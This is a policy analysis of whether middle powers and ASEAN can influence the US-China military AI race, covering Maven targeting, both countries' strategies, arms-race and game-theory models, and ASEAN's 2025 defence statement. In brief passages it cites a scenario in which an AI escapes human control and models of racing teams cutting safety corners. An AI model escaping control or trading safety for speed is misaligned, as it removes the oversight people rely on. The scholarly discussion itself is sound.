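# Can middle powers and ASEAN shape the military AI race between the great powers?

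## Military AI competition and the states outside it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons or for logistics, sorting intelligence, choosing targets and supporting commanders' decisions. The United States and China run the two largest programmes, and each moves faster partly because of the other. Almost every other state is outside that contest and cannot match either programme, but may end up buying the resulting weapons, hosting them, or living next to a war fought with them. Over the past decade, some of these states have tried to influence the competition through regional defence meetings, summits, UN votes and treaty talks. Southeast Asia has more at stake than most regions, and its governments act largely through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

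### What military AI covers

Most military AI is not a weapon. The best-documented system in use is the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch.

The Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator picks a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. The version at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.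 Adding Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, let the system answer questions in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Maven saves staff and time. In exercises, about 20 people in one US Army corps used it to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of some 2,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites this comparison. US forces then used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, though many teams worked in parallel. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking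 Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

A person still approves each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." But on the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) reports a US investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. According to Breaking Defense, the reported cause was outdated intelligence. No public evidence shows what part, if any, Maven played in choosing the target. The case does show that human approval does not prevent such strikes when the person approving them relies on wrong data.

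Militaries also use two other kinds of AI system. GenAI.mil gives three million US military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for everyday work. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These drones are close to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Diplomats working on military AI have spent most of their time on autonomous weapons, but the system that mattered most in the Iran war was a decision aid.

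### The American and Chinese programmes

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set current American policy on military AI in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Hegseth describes an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins". He orders the department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive any testing, contracting or hiring rule not set by statute. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what its users intend.

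Donald Trump then issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It justifies haste on the grounds that competitors kept deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy". Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

Neither Hegseth's January strategy nor Trump's June memorandum names China. Both refer to "adversaries", and Trump's adds "competitors". But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the "increasingly aligned adversaries" that the spending is meant to counter. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* presents the strategy as partly a response to China's build-up,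 and CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as part of an effort to keep technological dominance over China.

The Pentagon wants much more money for drones and autonomous systems, but Congress may not approve it all. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a somewhat narrower category. One small unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received $225.9 million in 2026 and could get up to $54.6 billion under the 2027 request. The draft bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The gap between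 the request and the bill overstates the disagreement, because the administration sought $350 billion of its total defence budget through a separate bill.

Delivery has been uneven too. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of ten posts by February 2026. The department has been more active in removing limits. When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In May it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. A foreign government asking for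 similar limits would have less leverage than Anthropic did, since Claude was already running inside Maven.

The Chinese term for the equivalent effort is "intelligentisation", which Xi Jinping has made a top priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Chinese military writers describe warfare as moving from machines to networks and data, and now to a stage in which the side that best combines human and machine judgement decides faster. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. It found plans to use AI throughout the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, by combining data from different services and getting many machines to work together. The most ambitious goal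 is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. This literature therefore presents the United States as the standard to reach, while American documents present rivals as a reason to move quickly.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA wants to buy decision aids for commanders, systems that read huge volumes of public data to inform strategy, and tools for sensing and surveillance, especially at sea and in space. An article in the PLA's newspaper, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), calls the future form of air war "inevitably intelligentized", but Chinese officers argue about this. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) cites Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, who holds that winning still depends on human initiative and creativity. Many of the decision-makers whom Wang and colleagues studied also accept that linking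 everything together may create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

No reliable figure exists for Chinese spending on military AI, so any ratio of American to Chinese spending on it is a guess. Beijing announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (about $250 billion) for 2025, without a line for AI, and outside estimates of its actual defence spending are higher. The two countries' programmes are also less separate than their budgets suggest. Chinese researchers have reportedly used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters).

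### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In an arms race, each side builds up its military partly in response to the other. By that definition, there is a simple case for calling the military AI competition between the United States and China an arms race. Hegseth uses the phrase, Trump cites what competitors are deploying, and the PLA measures itself against the American military. Each government also accepts drawbacks, such as less thorough testing on the American side, that would be harder to justify without the other as a rival.

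Against this, much of the build-up may have causes other than great-power competition. Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argue that China's military AI mainly serves to make the country resilient by protecting supply chains from sanctions, upgrading industry and shaping global standards. They see the PLA more as insurance than as an instrument of conquest, according to a second-hand account in Hvylya's *Beijing's Real Theory of Victory Does Not Require Firing a Shot*. Comments by American officials give some support to the same idea. They cited the fighting in Ukraine when they presented the drone budget, and Stanley, asked to look ahead, said his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether the Pentagon's computing capacity could keep up with demand from its own users.

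The Hudson argument is weaker than it seems, because an insurance policy that deters intervention must deter somebody, and China has most reason to expect intervention from the United States. The two countries are therefore still in a real arms race in the modest sense of the definition, though the build-up has several other causes too. The word "race" is misleading in that it suggests a finish line. Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, observes in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* that neither government has much idea where that line is. Kane and Chaudhry add that advantage goes to the military that spreads a technology widely, not to the one that fields it first. The mixture of causes limits what outside states can achieve, since easing suspicion between Washington and Beijing would slow only the part of the build-up that comes from suspicion.

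### Great, middle and small powers

The great powers in this report are the United States and China. Russia is also important on some questions, especially where a forum needs its consent. A middle power is too weak to dominate others but has enough wealth, skill or diplomatic standing to start and lead coalitions. A small power can join a coalition, host it or help to draft its texts, but rarely has the influence to lead one alone. Scholars disagree over whether to sort states by resources or by behaviour, and the choice matters for some of the countries that appear most often in military AI diplomacy.

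South Korea is a middle power by either measure. It has one of the world's fifteen or so largest economies, makes most of the world's memory chips and a growing share of its exported tanks and artillery, and has led diplomacy on military AI. It is also a US ally and hosts American troops, which limits how far it will push Washington. The Netherlands has only 18 million people, but the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and The Hague has long hosted international courts and conferences. In 2023 the two countries began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

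Indonesia qualifies for different reasons. It has more than 280 million people, Southeast Asia's largest economy and a seat in the G20, and it often leads within ASEAN, but it has little military AI of its own. Singapore is harder to classify. It has about six million people and presents itself as a small state, having founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992. But it spends more on defence than any of its neighbours, and its diplomats often act like those of a middle power. It has also spoken out on military AI, warning in July 2026 that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right" in military operations, in the words of CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026).

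### ASEAN and what it stands to lose

Five states founded ASEAN in 1967, and it now has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste (which joined in October 2025) and Vietnam. The group includes a city-state that is among the world's richest countries, communist one-party states, an absolute monarchy and a country in civil war. Two rules hold it together. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and they do not interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN has no army or common defence policy and cannot force a member to do anything.

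What it does have is a place at the centre of the region's diplomacy. "ASEAN centrality" is the claim that ASEAN should convene the region's security meetings and set their agenda. The larger powers have mostly gone along with it, because ASEAN threatens none of them and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other as host. The practical result is three forums that seat both:

- The ADMM-Plus brings ASEAN's defence ministers together with those of eight partners: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The narrower ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) is for members only.
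- The ASEAN Regional Forum gathers foreign ministers from a wider circle that includes the European Union and North Korea.
- The East Asia Summit is for heads of government, from ASEAN and the same eight partners.

Defence officials use the first of these for practical cooperation, so it is the most likely place for work on military AI. Taking part may not bring influence, however. The great powers can join ASEAN's work easily because it runs on consensus, but that also makes it hard for ASEAN's own members to steer.

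The South China Sea gives Southeast Asia a direct stake in military AI competition. China claims most of the sea, including areas also claimed by Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei, and waters where Indonesia has rights to fish and drill. An international tribunal found in 2016 that China's claim had no legal basis, but China rejects the ruling. American, Chinese and local ships and aircraft frequently meet there. The PLA's interest in using AI for surveillance at sea therefore directly affects these states, as does any American plan to deploy large numbers of cheap drones there.

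Southeast Asia has ties to both the United States and China. The Philippines and Thailand are US treaty allies, and the US Senate's draft defence bill includes $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines. China has been ASEAN's largest trading partner since 2009. Most governments respond by hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival great powers to avoid depending on or being committed to either. Singapore gives American warships and aircraft regular access to its bases. In December 2025, the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025) reported that Chinese forces were also holding joint drills there.

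Hedging extends to technology. Noor's *Great Power Competition in Technology* recalls that five Southeast Asian states were considering Huawei equipment for their 5G networks in 2019 when Washington imposed trade restrictions on the company. Hass expects the same pressure over AI, with Washington promoting its own chips and models while policing the flow of chips through the region to China. He warns that pressing too hard could drive governments towards Chinese suppliers. Hass is writing about AI in general, but Claude's role in Maven and the Chinese researchers' use of American models suggest that a government's choice of civilian AI supplier will soon have military consequences too.

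### Four tests of influence

Private talks may change a good deal even when a well-attended summit changes nothing. Later sections assess each route of influence with four tests, which run roughly from the easiest concession to the hardest.

1. Do the great powers attend? The Royal Australian Air Force, in a teaching note for its members, describes the United States and China as "less engaged" at a recent summit on military AI. That is a weak result on the easiest of the tests.
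2. Do they endorse a text? Both did so in 2023, when they backed the call to action from the first REAIM summit. It bound nobody.
3. Do they change declared policy? In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
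4. Do they change what they build and how they operate? If the Pentagon redesigned a drone so that it could not attack without a human command, and did so because of an outside demand, that would count.

The November understanding shows why the third test must be applied carefully. In a single interview, Bessent said first that it covered "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would not cover most drone strikes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It is also unclear how much credit smaller states deserve. The two leaders met in Shenzhen on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit that several ASEAN members also attended, so smaller states helped provide the occasion, but Bessent described a deal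 between two men. A route of influence passes a test only if there is some reason to think the great power would have acted differently without it.

The fourth test matters most in a war, and statements are a poor guide to it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, two Pentagon officials signed a memorandum saying that a new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin working by 1 October 2027. The command is to build and sustain uncrewed forces at scale. Nothing in Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed would prevent this.

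## How an arms race works and what a third party can change

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One buys weapons to protect itself, and the other buys weapons too because it cannot be sure the first government's are only for protection. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Researchers have also modeled arms races with equations and game theory, and a state outside the race can use these models to work out what it would have to change to slow one.

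### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that a household can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbours, but a state usually cannot protect itself without alarming other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten German trade and colonies whatever the British intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain, and Jervis accepts that it was.

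Governments make this worse when they assume that their good intentions are obvious. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. On that reasoning, the other side's alarm is evidence of hostility. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but it did not consider what would happen if neither did.

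Technology also affects the security dilemma, which Jervis considers worst when attacking is easier than defending and when neither side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive military AI are hard to tell apart. Software that finds targets for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and a satellite can count an enemy's ships but can't inspect the models running on them.

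The dilemma does not explain every arms race, since some states are aggressive. In the 1930s many British leaders believed that needless suspicion had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. An outsider who urges both sides to reassure each other assumes that both would accept roughly the status quo. China claims most of the South China Sea, which makes that an uncomfortable assumption for several ASEAN members.

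### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model, whose later career Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces, has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The terms a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms m and n measure how strongly the cost of the arms a country already has restrains it from adding more. The terms g and h measure grievance, the hostility that would make each country arm even if the other had no arms.

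The race settles at a fixed level only if mn is greater than ab. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds b/n units in reply, the first answers with a/m times that amount, and so on. The build-up dies out if ab is smaller than mn, because each round is smaller than the last, but if ab is larger, the rounds keep growing and the build-up never stops on its own.

In a hypothetical case where a and b are 0.8 and the other four terms are 1, each country settles at an arms level of g/(m − a), which is 5. If it did not react to its rival, it would settle at 1, so four fifths of its arms result from the rivalry.

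| Change, made on both sides (illustrative) | Each side settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Grievance falls by 10%, to 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Reaction falls by 10%, to 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Restraint rises by 10%, to 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Reaction falls to 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Reaction rises to 1.1 | Never settles |

Cutting grievance lowers the arms level only in proportion. Lowering reaction or raising restraint has a larger effect, because both act on every round of the exchange. An outsider with influence in only one capital could also slow both sides. If just one country's reaction falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that country's arms level settles at about 3.1 and its rival's at about 3.5.

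The evidence for the model is weak. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But Smith points out that spending can also grow this way because of domestic pressure, or because both sides are responding to a third party. Most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction scheme "highly dubious, if not completely false".

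Nobody can run even this test for military AI, because China does not publish its military AI spending. The equations still help identify what could matter, but they cannot forecast the size of either country's programme.

### What happens when a third state arms

An arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair is stable. With the same illustrative numbers, if each of three states reacts at 0.8 to each of the other two, its combined reaction is 1.6 against a restraint of 1, and the race never settles. Each reaction would have to stay below 0.5 for the race to be stable. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, reached the same result for a contest of all against all, and explained it by each country's fear that the other two will combine against it. When two of the three openly ally against the third, Hunter's model predicts an early build-up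 until the weaker side nears parity, and then a decline. The effect of a third state therefore depends on its alignment as well as on how much it buys.

When Winston Churchill ran the British navy, he complained that small states were buying large warships that might one day join a fleet against Britain through purchase, alliance or threat. "It is sport to them. It is death to us," he wrote, in a passage that Jervis quotes.

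Equal reactions are unrealistic for Southeast Asia, since neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to respond to a few dozen Malaysian drones. If the great powers ignore the third state, they still settle at 5 each, and the third state bears the cost alone by arming up to 9. But in the same example, the three-way race becomes unstable once each great power reacts to the third state at more than 0.125, less than a sixth of its reaction to its main rival. A small economy would run out of money sooner than this example assumes. If its restraint term is 4 instead of 1, the limit rises to 0.5.

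A small state is most likely to provoke such a reaction by hosting a great power's forces, because the rival will count those forces as the great power's own. Buying weapons for itself is less likely to do so, though its neighbours may still react.

### The choice to race or hold back

Richardson wrote, in a line Smith quotes, that his equations only describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory instead assumes that each government works out its best move given what it expects the other to do. The payoffs below are again illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

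| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both held back.

Suppose outsiders impose a penalty, c, on a state that races while its rival holds back. Racing alone is then worth 4 − c, so if c is above 1, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Both states then prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will still race if it expects the other to.

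A government's better choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth (4 − c)p + (1 − p), so restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least 1/c. The government would need to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back if c is 1.25, 50% sure if c is 2, and 25% sure if c is 4.

Outsiders can also help by making misplaced trust less harmful. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. He recommended inspection and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. Suppose early warning raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5. With c still at 2, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back falls from a half to a third.

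Repetition also encourages restraint, even if no outsider penalizes racing. Suppose the original game is repeated indefinitely, and each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. If cheating is detected after one round, restraint is worthwhile for a government that values the next round at least 33% as much as the present one. If detection takes two rounds, that threshold rises to about 58%. The gain from cheating therefore depends heavily on how long it stays hidden, and an outsider with good sensors or trusted inspectors could shorten that time.

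### How many racers, and what they know

The models that deal directly with AI mostly describe races to build a very powerful general system rather than competition between armed forces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but agree that it can include an arms race in military uses. The models of races to build general systems are still useful for what they show about cutting corners.

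*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

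The table applies their formulas to one illustrative case, in which the range of capability is as wide as the range of safety.

| Probability of disaster (illustrative) | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 3 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 3 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Each team knows everyone's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

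Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk in every row, and adding a third team raises it. The teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low, a race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own, as the last two columns show. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that saw no need to cut corners.

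This is compatible with Jervis's case for inspection because the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and his colleagues mean knowledge of how capable a rival is, while inspection shows whether a rival is keeping its word. A middle power that published a ranking of American and Chinese drone swarms might speed up the race, while one that helped confirm that both sides were testing their systems properly might slow it. Some inspections would reveal both kinds of information, which is one reason armed forces resist them.

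The model also assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first. Military AI has no finish line, so the figures in the table probably overstate the pressure to gamble.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a game in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all economically relevant work) and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, both then race if they think the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each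 pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, as in the stag hunt. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the danger of great-power war makes mutual restraint the best course for every state in a race to superintelligence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

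These results apply only partly to military AI. When a targeting system fails, it mostly harms the people it hits and the side that relied on it, so each government has less reason to fear its own side's recklessness than it would with superintelligence. The closest military equivalent to a shared catastrophe is a clash between American and Chinese forces that escalates before either government can stop it.

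### Models that include middle powers

Roussel and his co-writers leave other states out, but expect that more racers would leave less room for a pause. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) includes middle powers, but uses scenarios rather than equations. It assumes rapid progress and no international agreement. In its scenarios, the superpowers race until the one behind attacks the leader's AI programme, an AI escapes human control, or the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Middle powers have little chance of winning, and acting alone they largely cannot pressure a superpower into stopping.

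Middle powers might instead back one superpower and hope that it wins, which the same work calls the "Vassal's Wager". Their patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, they would have no defence if the patron later ignored their sovereignty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up by the same group, argues that most middle powers would do better to act together to deter anyone from building it.

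*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) offers a model closer to Southeast Asia's situation, in which wars involving smaller states could lead to a war between great powers. The model multiplies four terms: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often efforts to calm the crisis fail. Because the terms are multiplied, small states can reduce the risk without influencing all four. For example, if diplomacy defused 95% of dangerous crises instead of 90% (illustrative figures), the failure rate would fall from 10% to 5% and the risk would halve. The paper lists the South China Sea among the current high-risk cases.

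Kempkey and colleagues also judge it likely that smaller wars speed up military AI competition, because they show what works and spread it to others. A middle power could therefore accelerate a race it has not joined by fighting a war that both great powers study. These judgements cover the direction of each effect, not its size, and depend on smaller states obtaining capable AI.

### What an outsider could change

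Together, the models suggest four things that states outside the race might influence, though they do not have the same access to each.

- **Grievance.** Several ASEAN members are parties to the South China Sea disputes, so they can remove one source of friction directly. They have no comparable role in the quarrels over Taiwan or American technology restrictions.
- **Cost.** Outsiders can refuse bases, contracts or diplomatic support to a state that races, and a few could restrict exports that it needs.
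- **Information.** Hotlines, notifications and other confidence-building measures can show whether each side is holding back, and lower the harm if one is not.
- **The number of racers.** A state can decline to arm against its neighbours or to host one great power's systems. It can also pool its programme with friends, although the others may see the result as a new alliance against them.

Cost is the hardest of these to apply evenly on both sides. Most middle powers have more leverage over the great power they supply or host than over its rival, and in the two-player game one-sided pressure fails. If only A faces the cost, B still does best by racing whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. In Richardson's equations, one-sided pressure does work, because a weaker reaction on one side lowers arms on both. The game assumes that governments calculate in advance, while the equations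 assume that they mostly respond to what they see. Real governments do some of each, so one-sided pressure will probably achieve something, but less than Richardson's equations predict.

### Whether the stakes are too high

Many people doubt that outside pressure matters when so much is at stake. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the US government would not let another country dictate its AI policy, because defying such pressure is both an easy political win at home and a strategic necessity. Leicht credits the plan for collective deterrence with stating openly what it would require, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. If every payoff in the game were a hundred times larger, the gain from racing alone would be 100 and an outside penalty of 2 would make no difference. A lead that might decide a war over Taiwan is worth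 more to either government than anything Indonesia or the Netherlands could take away.

An outsider only has to outweigh what a great power would gain by racing alone instead of sharing in mutual restraint, minus the drawbacks it already faces, such as accidents, alarmed allies and expense, not the whole stake. If the stake is 100 and those drawbacks already come to 90, a coalition needs to add a little more than 10. The penalty needed also varies from one practice to another. Neither government gains much by flying autonomous drones dangerously close to the other's crewed ships, so a modest penalty might be enough to stop that, even if no penalty would make either give up AI targeting.

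The effect of better information depends less on the stakes than the effect of changing costs does. In the repeated game, multiplying every payoff by a hundred leaves the thresholds of a third and 58% unchanged, so faster detection helps just as much. But it helps only if there is a next round. If one side could gain a permanent advantage before anyone noticed, it would have no reason to fear later retaliation, and outsiders would have very little influence. So far military AI has looked more like a long contest with temporary leads, such as the one between jammers and drones in Ukraine.

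## ASEAN's defence meetings and what they have done on military AI

ASEAN's defence ministers meet every year with counterparts from eight partners, including the United States and China, so they can regularly raise military AI with both great powers. The ASEAN ministers have adopted one joint statement on the subject, in February 2025. They issued it without the eight partners and did not ask the United States or China to do anything.

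### How a proposal moves through the system

A proposal starts when one or a few members draft a paper and look for co-sponsors. Brunei, Singapore and Thailand did this in 2025 with a paper on protecting undersea infrastructure such as cables and pipelines, according to *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025), a release from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF).

Officials from the members' defence ministries then review the wording, first in a working group. On 29 June 2026 the Philippines, that year's chair, convened this group by video to review the drafts for October's ministerial meetings, according to Bernama's *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives* (2026). More senior officials then discuss new proposals and draft declarations, and prepare for a parallel meeting with the partners, as Vietnam's People's Army Newspaper reported of the 2026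 round. Ministers adopt the result by consensus, and by then any wording that a member cannot accept has usually been removed.

ASEAN has no joint military staff, so much of the practical work falls to the experts' working groups of the ADMM-Plus. The seven groups cover disaster relief, maritime security, military medicine, counter-terrorism, peacekeeping, mine clearance and cyber security, and none deals specifically with AI. Each has one co-chair from ASEAN and one from a partner, and works in three-year cycles. The current cycle runs from 2024 to 2027. The groups hold workshops, table-top exercises and field exercises, in which American and Chinese officers can train together.

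The partners also take part in the annual ADMM-Plus. A joint text there now needs the consent of nineteen governments, which can be hard to get. In November 2015 the ministers dropped a planned declaration because the United States and China could not agree whether to mention the South China Sea.

A member that wants action on military AI can therefore seek a text from ASEAN's own members or from the whole ADMM-Plus. ASEAN's members may agree on more, but they cannot commit the great powers. An ADMM-Plus text would put both great powers on record, but it could contain only what both accept. On AI, ASEAN has so far sought texts only from its own members.

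### The statement of February 2025

The ministers adopted their statement on AI at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025, two months after the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the same subject. The statement has thirteen paragraphs of background followed by four commitments (ASEAN, 2025).

The background is the more candid part. The ministers acknowledge that their own armed forces are already adopting AI, and name its risks as "an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and lowering the threshold for conflict". They also accept that safeguards are needed, some of them to preserve "human judgement and control" when force is used. But neither the arms race nor human control reappears in what they committed themselves to do:

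1. Promote the responsible use of AI in defence, and ensure that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines".
2. Help the members with weaker technology to catch up, through training, joint research, shared lessons and technology transfer.
3. Build up knowledge of AI together, using existing bodies that mostly work on cyber defence.
4. Encourage the ADMM-Plus working groups to take up AI "where appropriate".

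Only the first of these restrains anyone, and it restrains less than it seems to. It settles who must answer for what a machine does but doesn't limit what the machine may do. A commander could send out an autonomous weapon to find its own targets, accept full responsibility for the results and still comply. But after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, a government that had made this commitment could not simply blame the software.

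The other three commitments are about building capacity. A defence ministry needs to understand AI to judge a supplier's claims, supervise its own forces and negotiate well over rules. But building capacity does not in itself limit how armed forces use AI. A programme that helps ten armed forces adopt AI faster, without any agreement on how they will use it, could even add a little to the suspicion that the ministers were worried about.

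The ministers' statement sets no limit on any weapon or use, and it does not define "AI in the defence sector". The ministers did not promise to notify one another before deploying AI-enabled drones near a border, and they set no timetable and gave nobody the job of reporting on progress. The statement does not name the United States or China, and it mentions "external partners" only as countries to work with and learn from. Of the four things that an outsider might change about an arms race (grievance, cost, information and the number of racers), the ministers addressed only information. They did not address the most useful kind, because exchanging best practices does not show one government whether another is holding back.

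The need for consensus explains some of these gaps, because member governments that lean towards different great powers would all have had to support a request to either one. It does not explain the lack of a date for a progress report, since setting one would not have offended Washington or Beijing.

### What the region's own experts proposed

Six months later, defence research institutes from nine ASEAN members met in Pattaya, Thailand, to discuss what the ministers should do next. The institutes belong to a network called NADI, which is formally unofficial, although serving officers gave many of the presentations. NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) does not list Cambodia, which had fought a five-day border war with Thailand the month before.

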